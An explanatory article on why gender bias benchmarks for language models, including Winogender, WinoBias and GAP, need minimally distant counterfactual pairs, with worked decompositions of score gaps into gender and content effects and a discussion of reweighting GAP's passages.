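# Why gender bias benchmarks need minimally distant counterfactual pairs

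## What gender bias benchmarks measure and what a counterfactual pair is

A gender bias benchmark is a test set for measuring whether a language model treats men and women differently. It contains texts with known right answers, some about men and some about women, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Several of the best-known benchmarks use coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person or thing a word such as "she" refers to.

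Working out who a pronoun refers to is often trivial. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", where Robert is the only person "he" could refer to. In "The cashier told the customer that her card was declined", grammar allows either person. Readers pick the customer because customers are the ones who pay by card, and they would pick the customer just as quickly if the sentence had "his". The sentence is useful for measuring bias because understanding it takes some knowledge of shops but no knowledge of who tends to work in them. If a model's answer changes with the pronoun, the model is using irrelevant information.

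### From answers to a bias score

The usual score compares two success rates. Suppose a model finds the right person in 80 of 100 texts with masculine pronouns and in 70 of 100 texts with feminine ones. The accuracy difference, masculine minus feminine, is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of feminine to masculine accuracy is 0.875. Equal success would give a difference of zero and a ratio of one. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found that most metrics of this kind use the difference and that ratios are rare. Some benchmarks replace accuracy with F1, which combines the share of the model's pronoun-to-person links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds.

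The two rates can also come from two kinds of sentence instead of from men and women. On WinoBias, a 2018 benchmark, the score is accuracy on sentences that fit an occupational stereotype minus accuracy on sentences that go against it. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) still use that score in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*. They tested five open-weight models of modest size with cleanly written prompts and found gaps from 6.7 points (Qwen2.5 32B) to 29.2 points (Llama 3.1 8B). They collected ten answers per sentence, five for each order of the two candidates, because models tend to favour an option for its position in the list.

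Either way, the arithmetic is simple. The hard part is choosing which texts to compare, which depends on what one thinks a fair model would do.

### Two standards of fairness

*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) defines a gender-neutral model as one that relies on the meaning of a text, and not on the gender information in it, to make its predictions. A text's content is everything apart from its gendered reference, including its length, number of names, topic and sentence structure. Under this definition, which underlies the argument for pairs, the content alone should determine the prediction. We can test this by holding the content fixed, changing the gender, and seeing whether the model's result changes. The size of any change is the gender effect.

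Another standard is equal performance on real texts about men and real texts about women, even if the texts differ in other ways. Czarnowska and colleagues use the field's terms for the two standards. Group fairness compares scores on different sets of examples, one set per group, while counterfactual fairness compares scores on variations of the same sentence. They classified 22 published metrics, 16 of them as group fairness metrics.

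The counterfactual standard started outside language processing. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for decisions about people, such as predicting success in law school. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to another demographic group. Formally, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′,

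P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the person's group and X is everything else on record. The square brackets mark the prediction that would result if the group were set to that value and the person's unobserved background traits stayed the same. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer that prices by colour will overcharge them, even though its formula doesn't include race. This pricing fails the definition because if the driver's race were different, the colour of the car might be different too.

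Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied a much narrower form of the question to text by swapping only the words that name an identity. Their starting case was a classifier for toxic comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They call a classifier f fair if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every swapped version x′, where ε is a small tolerance. In a gender benchmark, changing "she" to "he" in a woman's biography therefore produces the same biography with different pronouns, not the one that a man with the same career would have received. The swap tests how a model responds to a text and leaves aside how people came to write it.

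Garg and colleagues point out that a model can meet either standard, group parity or the counterfactual one, and completely fail the other. To apply their argument to pronouns, suppose that all the women in a test set are tennis players and all the men are generals. A model that resolves every passage correctly has perfect group parity, but it might still make a mistake on a passage about a female general. Another model might give the same answer whenever "he" and "she" are swapped, but handle military prose well and sports reporting badly. It would pass every counterfactual test and still score far better on the men. Researchers still treat the two standards separately. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), for example, measures them with separate metrics before examining how they relate. There is disagreement about which standard a benchmark should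 serve, but only the counterfactual one needs pairs.

### Winogender and WinoBias

A minimally distant pair is two texts that differ only in gendered words, pronouns and names. The edit that turns one into the other is called a gender swap. In 2018 two groups independently built coreference benchmarks from such pairs and published them in papers with almost the same title.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, start from an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son reaches the hospital, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, and most people reportedly fail to see it. Their benchmark, Winogender, puts programs in a similar position. One of its pairs is:

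- The cashier told the customer that his card was declined.
- The cashier told the customer that her card was declined.

The card belongs to the customer in both sentences. A companion template has the same opening but ends "shift ended soon", which makes the cashier the right answer. A program that always chose the customer would therefore get half the sentences right, with either pronoun. The full set of 720 sentences covers 60 occupations, with two templates for each, two versions of the other person (a specific role such as "the customer", or just "someone") and three pronouns (he, she and they). To check that gender was irrelevant to the answers, the researchers collected ten human judgments on every sentence. Of the 7,200 judgments, 94.9% matched the intended answer, and the majority vote matched it on all but two of the 720 sentences, both of which used "they".

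The programs of the time did much worse. A rule-based system resolved 68% of the male-female pairs differently, an older statistical system 28%, and a neural one 13%. All three linked masculine pronouns to the occupation more often than feminine ones. The rule-based system did so for 72% of masculine pronouns and 29% of feminine ones, and the neural system for 87% and 80%. The occupation is the right answer in only half of the sentences, so the neural system's mistake was mostly that it chose the occupation too often for both genders, and gender had a smaller effect. It would be hard to distinguish these two problems without the pairs.

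*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents WinoBias, a benchmark that names two occupations in each sentence. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and it still does if "he" is changed to "she". WinoBias uses US labour statistics in which women made up 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries, so the "he" version fits the stereotype and the "she" version goes against it. The full set has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations.

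Working out who the pronoun refers to in some WinoBias sentences, like the one about the overwhelmed physician, requires world knowledge. In others, grammar is enough. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" cannot be the secretary, or the word would be "himself". On the sentences that require world knowledge, the best neural system of the day scored an F1 of 76.0 when the answer matched the stereotype and 49.4 when it did not. On the sentences where grammar is enough, the scores were 88.7 and 75.2, so the gap fell by about half, from 26.6 points to 13.5. The average gap over three systems and both kinds of sentence was 21.1 points. The systems seem to have relied on gender mainly when they had few other cues.

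### What the hand-written sets give up

Researchers achieved this control by using artificial text. WinoBias covers 40 jobs and gives each the same weight. Its sentences follow two basic templates, and long runs of such sentences don't occur outside tests. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, value the controlled setting but warn that synthetic tests may miss biases that emerge when people use a model in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, note that both sets are so widely used that newer models may have seen them in training.

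Zhao and colleagues provided some evidence on how far a WinoBias gap carries over to ordinary text. They replaced names with neutral codes and then swapped the genders throughout the development portion of OntoNotes, a large general-purpose corpus commonly used to train coreference systems. The neural system's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9, and an older feature-based system's fell from 61.3 to 60.3. Both drops are tiny compared with a gap of 26.6 points. The researchers concluded that systems often ignore gender when a text offers enough other clues, and they describe WinoBias as an adversarial test. That seems right, though the overall OntoNotes score is an insensitive measure of gender bias. Easy cases, such as a repeated name, heavily outnumber ambiguous pronouns in the corpus, so even a sizeable gender effect on the hard cases would barely change the score.

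Hand-written templates can also be flawed. In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) re-examined Winogender and found paired templates that were not parallel and an uneven mix of grammatical cases, with 89 templates for forms like "he" and only 4 for forms like "him". About 17% of the sentences needed rewording before "they" would fit. On the repaired and enlarged version, the systems they tested scored 10 F1 points lower on average. Most of that drop reflects how hard the sentences are and doesn't undermine the logic of the he-she pairs, but it suggests that the original set made coreference systems look more capable than they were.

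Rudinger and colleagues had already cautioned that a good result does not prove a system is free of gender bias, although a bad result can demonstrate bias. This caveat applies to both benchmarks.

### GAP: real text in equal numbers

To avoid artificial sentences, a team at Google collected real ones in 2018 for GAP (Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns). Webster, Recasens and colleagues argued in *Mind the GAP* that the hand-made sets were small and did not necessarily reflect the difficulties systems meet in practice, while existing collections of real text underrepresented women. Fewer than a quarter of the gendered pronouns in the OntoNotes test portion are feminine.

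GAP is a set of Wikipedia passages, each with a pronoun and two names of the same gender that the pronoun could refer to. In one, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's curling team and moves back to the town where "she had spent her junior days". The system has to identify "she" as Fujisawa, and gender doesn't help because both candidates are women. The set has 4,454 passages and so 8,908 labelled pronoun-name pairs. These are not counterfactual pairs, which match a text with its gender swap. GAP's bias score is the F1 on feminine passages divided by the F1 on masculine ones. Four existing coreference systems scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the development portion, so all of them did worse on the feminine passages.

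The search of Wikipedia returned nine masculine passages for every feminine one, so the team sampled feminine passages more heavily to reach a one-to-one ratio. Human raters then marked many feminine passages as having both names refer to the same woman, typically under a stage name and a married name, or as a character and the actress who plays her. The team dropped these passages, then removed masculine passages to restore the balance.

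That last step made the numbers equal but did not create pairs. The team only had to match the count, so any masculine passages would do. GAP has no version of the Fujisawa passage in which a male curler moves back to his home town. It has passages about other men, perhaps a general or a horse breeder, that differ in length, topic and the names they contain. GAP is therefore an unpaired benchmark, because its masculine and feminine passages are different texts. These differences do not average out. Kocijan and colleagues counted the names and found that feminine passages contain more on average.

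People who know the datasets well can still mistake a balanced dataset for one with minimal pairs. Zhang and colleagues first say, correctly, that GAP differs from minimal-pair designs, but later in the same discussion they conclude that it "effectively contains minimal pair scenarios across gender" and so permits a comparison without confounding. They cite the even split of labels, the good agreement among raters and the careful filtering, but these describe the masculine and feminine halves as wholes and don't give any individual passage a counterfactual partner.

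Whether this is a flaw depends on what GAP is for, and Xie and colleagues note that its creators never said which definition of fairness they had in mind. Under group fairness, the ratio needs no pairs. A ratio below 1 means that a system resolves Wikipedia's passages about women less well than its passages about men, which is worth knowing whatever the cause. Many readers take a ratio of 0.9 to mean that the system did worse because the pronoun was "she", but GAP can't support this stronger claim because it has no passages that differ only in the pronoun.

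## How unpaired data mixes content with gender

Suppose a researcher takes an unpaired benchmark such as GAP and writes the missing copies, so that every passage about a man gets a feminine version and every passage about a woman gets a masculine one. A model now has four accuracies instead of two:

- m1, on the originally masculine texts as they stand
- f1, on the same texts after a gender swap
- m2, on the originally feminine texts after a gender swap
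- f2, on the originally feminine texts as they stand

Without the copies, the researcher has only m1 and f2, and the accuracy difference is m1 − f2. The texts used to measure m1 and f2 differ in both gender and content.

### Splitting the gap in two

We can get from f2 to m1 by changing one thing at a time. If we change the gender first, we pass through m2:

m1 − f2 = (m2 − f2) + (m1 − m2)

The first bracket compares two versions of the same texts, so it is a gender effect. The second compares different texts that all have masculine pronouns, so it is a content effect. If we change the content first, we pass through f1 instead:

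m1 − f2 = (m1 − f1) + (f1 − f2)

Here the gender effect comes from the originally masculine texts, and the content effect from comparing two sets that both have feminine pronouns. Neither order is more correct than the other, so it makes sense to average them:

m1 − f2 = [(m1 − f1) + (m2 − f2)] / 2 + [(m1 − m2) + (f1 − f2)] / 2

The first half is the average gender effect and the second half is the average content effect. This is algebra, so it holds for any four numbers. But both halves include f1 and m2, and an unpaired benchmark has neither. A gap of 6 points could be a gender effect of 6 and no content effect, or the reverse, or a gender effect of −10 and a content effect of 16. Xie and colleagues distrust GAP's score as a measure of gender bias under their definition for this reason. They built a dataset that has all four kinds of text.

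Demographers faced the same problem long before language models existed. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the solution to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa. One city can have a higher death rate than another because people of the same age are more likely to die there, or only because more of its people are old. Kitagawa split the difference between two rates into a part due to the mix of categories, such as age groups, and a part due to the rates within each category.

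For a benchmark, the categories are types of text. Let p_k be the share of type k among the originally masculine texts and q_k its share among the originally feminine ones. Let m_k and f_k be the model's accuracy on masculine and feminine versions of that type. Kitagawa's two parts are then

content effect = Σ (p_k − q_k) × (m_k + f_k) / 2

gender effect = Σ (m_k − f_k) × (p_k + q_k) / 2

If accuracy depends only on type and gender, these equal the two halves of the formula above.

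Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973, and Oaxaca used it to estimate how much of the pay gap between men and women came from discrimination. But nobody can observe what a particular woman would have earned as a man, so the gap that remains after adjusting for education and experience might come from discrimination or from something missing from the data. Benchmark builders, however, can write the masculine version of a feminine text and run the model on it.

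### A toy example

A model that ignores gender might get 90% of easy texts right and 60% of hard ones. If 70% of a benchmark's masculine texts are easy but only 50% of its feminine texts are, the model's accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81% on the masculine texts and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75% on the feminine ones. The benchmark therefore shows a 6-point gap in favour of men, even though the model would give the same answers if every "he" became "she". If the score is a ratio, as in GAP, the model gets 0.93 instead of 1.

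A model with a real bias might do 2 points better on the masculine version of any text, easy or hard. The last three rows of the table show what the benchmark would report for this same bias with different shares of easy texts.

| Case | Easy texts, masculine / feminine | m1 | f1 | m2 | f2 | Reported gap | Gender effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 70% / 50% | 81 | 81 | 75 | 75 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
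| Amplified | 70% / 50% | 83 | 81 | 77 | 75 | +8 | +2 | +6 |
| Reversed | 50% / 70% | 77 | 75 | 83 | 81 | −4 | +2 | −6 |
| Hidden | 50% / 56.7% | 77 | 75 | 79 | 77 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

In the amplified case, the measured bias is four times the true bias. In the reversed case, the model appears to favour women, and in the hidden case it appears to have no bias at all. The content effect in this example is the 30-point gap between easy and hard texts multiplied by the difference in the share of easy texts, so a difference of less than 7 percentage points is enough to cancel the bias.

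The benchmark can't reliably rank models by bias either, even though they are all tested on the same texts and so face the same imbalance, because the content effect also depends on how much each model's accuracy drops on hard texts. Suppose a second model also ignores gender, but scores 90% on easy texts and 80% on hard ones. With the original shares, its gap is 2 points, compared with 6 for the first model. A leaderboard would list the second model as less biased, although neither is biased and the second is just better at hard texts.

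The example assumed that the bias is the same on easy and hard texts, which is probably too simple. On WinoBias, the gap was about twice as large where grammar gave no help. Suppose that the masculine advantage is 0 on easy texts and 5 points on hard ones, and that 70% of the originally masculine texts and 50% of the originally feminine ones are still easy. The gender effect is then 1.5 points on the originally masculine texts and 2.5 points on the originally feminine ones, for an average of 2 points. The content effect is 5.5 points, and the reported gap is 7.5. The gap can still be split into content and gender effects, but the gender effect now depends on which texts the benchmark contains. This is also true of fully paired benchmarks, because each pair isolates the effect of gender on one text, and a different collection of pairs could have a different average.

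### The causal graph

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2025) uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what, to describe the same problem in tests of models that take images as input. A typical test shows a model photographs of men and women, asks whether each person could become a teacher, and subtracts the share of "yes" answers for women from the share for men. The men and women are in different photographs, so the test is unpaired.

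The graph has three nodes. G is the gender of the person, B is everything else in the picture, such as objects and background, and O is the model's output. The arrow from G to O is the direct influence that the test is supposed to measure. Gender can also influence the output through a second route, G → B → O, because men and women tend to appear in different surroundings and the surroundings affect the output. In a coreference benchmark, B would be content such as the number of names in a passage, and O would be a right or wrong answer.

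In symbols, the distribution of outputs for one gender is

p(o | g) = ∫ p(o | g, b) p(b | g) db

The first factor inside the integral is how the model responds to a given combination of gender and other features. The second is how common those features are in the benchmark's examples of that gender. Both factors change when we compare men with women. In the toy example, b has only two values, easy and hard, so the integral reduces to the sum 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60.

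The arrow from G to B needs care because a pronoun doesn't cause a Wikipedia passage to contain more names. The correlation might come from which people get articles or from how editors write about them. Research on causal fairness separates these possibilities into indirect effects, which pass through something the group itself influences, and spurious effects, which come from background factors correlated with the group.

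*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) works through the standard illustration, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Admission rates differed by 14% in favour of men. Gender could have affected the decisions directly, or it could have affected which department people applied to, and so their chances of getting in. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the overall admission rates fit either one.

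*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses a general formula that splits an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts, which closely matches the algebra above. If we start from the feminine texts, the direct part is the effect of changing only gender, m2 − f2. The indirect and spurious parts together make up the remainder, m1 − m2. A gender swap holds all of a text's content fixed, however it came to be correlated with gender, so a benchmark builder doesn't have to work out which correlations are indirect and which are spurious.

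In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) criticizes work on counterfactual fairness in text and images for usually stopping at the counterfactual comparison, without measuring which other mechanisms contribute to a disparity. With all four accuracies, we know the size of the content effect, but not whether it comes from the number of names, the length of the passages or the topic. This matters little to someone who only wants the gender effect. Someone who holds the group standard of fairness would count both routes in the graph as part of the problem, and would want to know what causes the content effect.

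### Why more texts don't help

Collecting more benchmark data reduces random error, which comes from which texts happened to be sampled. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas. If a model has accuracy s on n independent questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For the difference between two independent scores, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

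The toy model that ignores gender has accuracies of 81% and 75%, a gap of 6 points. With 100 texts of each gender, the interval is 6 ± 11.5 points, so a careful researcher would say that the test found no significant bias. With 1,000 of each, the size of GAP's test set, the interval is 6 ± 3.6. This excludes zero, so the researcher reports a statistically significant bias. With 10,000 of each, the interval narrows to 6 ± 1.1, and the researcher becomes even more certain of a bias that doesn't exist.

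The formulas are correct, and the estimate is converging on the true gap between masculine and feminine texts from this source, which is 6 points. But that gap isn't the gender effect. Plečko and Bareinboim point out more generally that statistical measures alone cannot separate causal mechanisms "even if an unlimited amount of data is available".

Better data and better models don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict outcomes for people, in medicine for example. It finds that when the underlying data differ between groups, the average performance of the best possible predictor generally differs too, even if the data are representative and unlimited. For example, the predictor does worse on a group whose outcomes are harder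 to predict. By the same reasoning, an ideal model that ignores gender could still make more mistakes on one gender's half of a benchmark if the passages in that half are more ambiguous.

Pairs remove the content effect, and they also reduce random error. Miller recommends paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for two versions of the same text. The variance of the difference is

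[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

where A and B are the scores on the two versions. A text that is hard with "he" is usually hard with "she", so the covariance is large and the variance is small. Suppose that a swap changes the result on 2% of pairs, always in favour of the masculine version, and that accuracy is 83% and 81%. With 1,000 pairs the interval is 2 ± 0.9 points. With 1,000 separate texts of each gender it would be 2 ± 3.4, even if the content were perfectly balanced, and it would take about 15 times as many texts to match the pairs. This is close to the best case. If some answers change in the other direction the advantage is smaller, though it remains substantial as long as most answers stay the same.

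### When unpaired texts are safe

Kitagawa's formula for the content effect multiplies a difference in shares by an accuracy. The effect is zero if the shares are equal. It is also zero if accuracy is the same for every type of text, because the differences in shares add up to zero. In the causal graph, the first condition removes the link between G and B, and the second removes the arrow from B to O. The effect can also be zero by chance, if the feminine texts are harder in one way and easier in another, but nobody could know that without measuring it.

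Randomising is the surest way to meet the first condition. A benchmark builder could take 2,000 passages that work with either gender and flip a coin for each to decide whether it gets "he" or "she". The benchmark would be unpaired, because each passage appears in only one gender, but any difference in content between the masculine and feminine texts would be due to chance. More data would help here, because chance imbalances shrink as the sample grows. However, the builder could also write both versions of every passage and get a more precise answer from the same material.

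For texts that already exist, the usual approach is to adjust for differences between the two groups. Kocijan and colleagues say that in a fair test, properties that might affect performance but are unrelated to the bias should be evenly distributed across the groups. If they aren't, we can weight the texts until they are. In the toy example, we would weight the feminine texts so that easy ones count for 70% of the total. The model that ignores gender then scores 81% on both halves, so the gap disappears. For the biased model in the amplified case, the weighted gap is 2 points, which is correct.

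This works because the toy example has only one relevant property and we know its value for every text. More generally, according to Pfohl and colleagues, a variable explains a performance gap if, among cases with the same value of that variable, the model's scores and the right answers no longer depend on the group. But real passages differ in many ways, and a researcher can only balance the properties that someone has thought of and labelled.

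*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) sets out what adjustment requires when the property under study is itself part of a text. Its examples are properties like positive wording in a product review, but gendered wording fits the same framework. The analyst must have accounted for all the content that matters (ignorability), and every kind of content must occur in both groups (overlap). If all the generals in a benchmark are men, no weighting can show how the model would handle a passage about a female general.

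The two requirements conflict. To capture all the relevant content, an analyst might use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and compare texts with similar numbers. But those numbers also encode the words that define the groups, so the groups separate and no comparable texts remain. Neubrander and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining overlap. If the best possible classifier guesses the group wrongly with probability R, then at most a share R/α of the texts can have a predicted probability of belonging to a given group between α and 1 − α. For example, with an error rate of 1%, at most a tenth of the texts have between a 10% and a 90% chance of belonging to either group. To preserve overlap, they propose deleting or masking the defining words before computing the numbers.

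To check roughly whether an unpaired gender benchmark is balanced, we can mask its pronouns, gendered nouns and names and test whether a classifier can still tell the masculine texts from the feminine ones. If it can, their content differs. If it can't, that is some evidence of balance, though a better classifier might succeed.

The second condition, that the content doesn't affect the model's behavior, can hold even in a badly unbalanced benchmark. If feminine passages are longer but a model performs equally well on long and short passages, the difference in length doesn't distort the bias score. A property can also have little effect on the score because it is only weakly related to gender. Hirota and colleagues found that changing the lighting in photographs, which had little correlation with gender in most of their benchmarks, barely changed the bias scores.

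But models differ in how sensitive they are to content, so a benchmark that is harmless for one may be misleading for another. The problem can persist as models improve, because a better model's gender effect is likely to be small too. With the original shares, a model that scores 99% on easy texts and 97% on hard ones would have a content effect of only 0.4 points. If its gender effect is 0.2 points, two thirds of the reported gap still comes from content.

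## What differs between the masculine and feminine halves of GAP

Kocijan and colleagues hand-labelled every personal name in GAP's 2,000 test passages to find out how the masculine and feminine halves differ. They then measured how much these differences affected a range of systems.

Masculine passages contain 5.55 names on average and feminine passages 6.30, so a program reading a feminine passage has more wrong names to choose from. The right name is also further from the pronoun on average. If we rank the names in each passage by their distance from the pronoun, with the closest as 1, the right name has an average rank of 1.86 in masculine passages and 2.32 in feminine ones. These differences are modest compared with the variation within each half, at a little under a quarter of a standard deviation for the number of names and about a third for the rank. The name count is therefore a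 poor guide to the gender of a single passage, but differences of this size are enough to shift a benchmark score, because the score is an average over many passages.

The counts don't show why the halves differ, and the two explanations here are guesses. Webster and colleagues noticed while oversampling feminine pronouns that many of them referred to film and television characters, and plot summaries often cover a whole cast in a few sentences. They also cite research showing that women's Wikipedia biographies are more likely to mention marriage or divorce, which would bring in a spouse's name. Passages in which both candidate names belonged to one woman are not the cause, because the GAP team had removed them from the data that Kocijan and colleagues counted.

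### Rules that ignore gender

Kocijan and colleagues ran some simple rules on GAP to see how these differences affect a bias score. One rule picks a personal name at random. The other three pick the nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest name to the pronoun, respectively. None of them uses gender, so any difference in their scores between the masculine and feminine halves must come from the passages.

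The researchers replaced F1 with accuracy because F1 can score two equally bad answers differently. One GAP passage reads "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison." Here "her" refers to Kathleen, and the other labelled candidate is Theresa. A program that answers "Theresa" gets an extra penalty for a false positive, while a program that answers "Myra" doesn't, because Myra isn't a labelled candidate. Accuracy only measures whether the program found the right name. To use it, the researchers had to drop the passages where neither candidate is right, about a tenth of the test set. The bias score is the ratio of feminine to masculine accuracy.

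The random rule scores 0.849, the nearest-name rule 0.776, and the third-nearest rule 1.347. The third-nearest rule does better on feminine passages simply because the right name is more often in third place there. Reading these scores as gender effects would make the first two rules look heavily biased against women and the third-nearest rule heavily biased against men.

We can estimate how near the right name is from these ratios and the rules' overall accuracies, if we assume the two halves are about the same size. The nearest name is the right one in about 46% of masculine passages and 36% of feminine ones. The right name is the fourth nearest or further away in about 7% of masculine passages and 17% of feminine ones.

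Webster and colleagues had seen signs of the problem when they released GAP. On the development portion, their random rule had an F1 ratio of 0.90 and their nearest-name rule had one of 0.85. Both fall within the 0.82 to 0.92 range they reported for four real coreference systems, so a ratio in that range is not enough to show that a system uses gender.

"Mind the GAP" tests whether the extra names cause the gap by letting the rules choose only between the two labelled candidates. With this restriction, the ratio of feminine to masculine scores rose from 0.85 to 0.94 for the rule that picks the nearest name. It rose from 0.89 to 1.00 for the rule that picks the closest name in the sentence's grammatical structure, and from 0.94 to 1.00 for the rule that prefers a name with the same grammatical role as the pronoun. The random rule went from 0.90 to 1.06, which looks like a bias towards women,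 but with only about 1,000 passages of each gender, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. These results are fairly good evidence that the extra names caused most of the rules' apparent bias. They also suggest that a test that offers the two candidates as options is less exposed to the problem than one where the system has to find the names itself.

### Weights instead of pairs

Kocijan and colleagues decided against repairing GAP by writing the missing gender-swapped copies because its passages come from Wikipedia, and swapping the gender of a historical figure produces a false statement that could affect systems unpredictably. Another option is to discard passages until the two halves match. Balancing either property alone would leave 75% of the passages, and balancing both would leave less than 70%. Each further property would probably require discarding more.

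Their solution keeps the passages but makes some count for more than others. Passage i gets a weight wᵢ, and a model's weighted accuracy on the masculine half is the total weight of the masculine passages it gets right, divided by the total weight of that half. With n passages in all, the weights have to meet these conditions:

- No weight is negative, since a negative weight would reward wrong answers.
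- The weights add up to n, so the average weight is 1.
- The masculine half and the feminine half have the same total weight.
- For every k, the passages with exactly k names have the same total weight in both halves.
- For every k, the passages whose right name is the k-th closest have the same total weight in both halves.

Many sets of weights satisfy all five conditions. Kocijan and colleagues choose the set that minimizes

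Σ max(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where the sum runs over every pair of passages of the same gender. In words, the weights within each half should be as equal as possible. Suppose two passages have a combined weight of 2. If each weighs 1, the larger weight is 1, but if one weighs 2 and the other 0, the larger weight is 2. Because the total for each half is fixed, minimizing this sum is the same as minimizing the differences between all pairs of weights, which is how the Gini index measures inequality of income.

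The conditions are all linear, but a maximum isn't, so the researchers add a helper variable mᵢⱼ for each pair, require it to be at least as large as both wᵢ and wⱼ, and minimize the sum of the helper variables instead. Minimizing the sum makes each helper variable equal the larger of its two weights. The result is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that ordinary software can solve.

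Equal weights are desirable because any weighting can introduce noise of its own. If C is the set of masculine passages that a model gets right, then weighting changes its masculine accuracy by

(2/n) × |Σ (wᵢ − λ)|, summed over the passages in C

where λ is the average weight of a masculine passage. If all the weights equal λ, the change is zero. The worst case is a model that gets exactly the heaviest passages right, or exactly the lightest. Nobody knows in advance which passages a future model will get right, so the method minimizes these worst cases, added up over every possible number of right answers.

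The same argument applies to unlabelled content. If C is the set of masculine passages about football, the method limits how far the weights can change football's share of the masculine half. Kocijan and colleagues wanted this limit partly because they think some differences between the halves, such as the number of unfamiliar words, may be a sign of bias and should stay in the score.

The conditions balance the number of names and the distance to the right name separately, so passages where both are large could still carry more weight in one half than in the other.

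Passages with unusual values are a bigger practical problem. If seven feminine passages and one masculine passage contain exactly 18 names, the masculine passage must weigh as much as all seven feminine ones together. Most of the actual weights are close to 1, but nine masculine passages have weights between 4.84 and 9.72. These nine account for some 6 or 7% of the masculine score, while nine ordinary passages would account for about 1%. A model that gets the heaviest one wrong loses about a percentage point of masculine accuracy, which moves its bias score by about 0.01. A passage with no counterpart in the other half must get a weight of zero. This affects fewer than 1% of passages, often long lists of names such as cast lists and family trees.

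Kocijan and colleagues therefore made a trimmed version, which excludes passages with more than 15 names and passages where the right name is in fifth place or further away. It has 1,670 passages, 865 masculine and 805 feminine. The ten largest weights now average 3.3, down from 6.29, although the single largest is still 7.68. They recommend this version because a few odd passages have less influence on it, but it leaves out the kinds of passage in which the two halves differ most.

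The table shows the bias scores of the simple rules when the weights balance one property, the other, or both.

| Rule | Unweighted | Number of names balanced | Distance balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random name | 0.849 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 1.000 |
| Nearest name | 0.776 | 0.804 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second-nearest name | 0.882 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Third-nearest name | 1.347 | 1.266 | 1.010 | 1.006 |

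The last column is mostly a check that the program ran correctly, because the conditions force these rules to score about 1. The partly balanced columns are more informative. Balancing the number of names raises the nearest-name rule's score only slightly, from 0.776 to 0.804, so the two properties are related, but correcting one doesn't correct the other. A researcher who noticed only the extra names could have published weights that balance the number of names but still give a rule that ignores gender a score of 0.80.

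### Sixteen trained systems

Kocijan and colleagues then applied the weights to 16 trained coreference models. Thirteen use BERT, a language model from 2018, or SpanBERT, a later variant that learns to predict whole phrases. The other three use recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The table gives the bias scores of seven of the 16 models.

| Model | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted and trimmed |
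|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT with extra training on Wikipedia names (WikiCREM) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| BERT-large coreference system | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| E2E (recurrent) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| E2E with adversarial training (recurrent) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Referential Reader (recurrent) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The full set of weights barely changed most of the 16 scores. Six stayed the same to two decimal places, six changed by 0.01, three by 0.02 and one by 0.03. The same weights had changed the simple rules' scores by 0.12 to 0.34.

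If extra names and longer distances had made these models look biased against women, the weights should have brought their scores closer to 1, but seven of the ten scores that changed moved further away. I wouldn't read much into any single change, since a difference of 0.01 could come from rounding or from one heavily weighted passage. The adversarially trained model's score rises by 0.02 with the full weights and falls by 0.01 with the trimmed ones.

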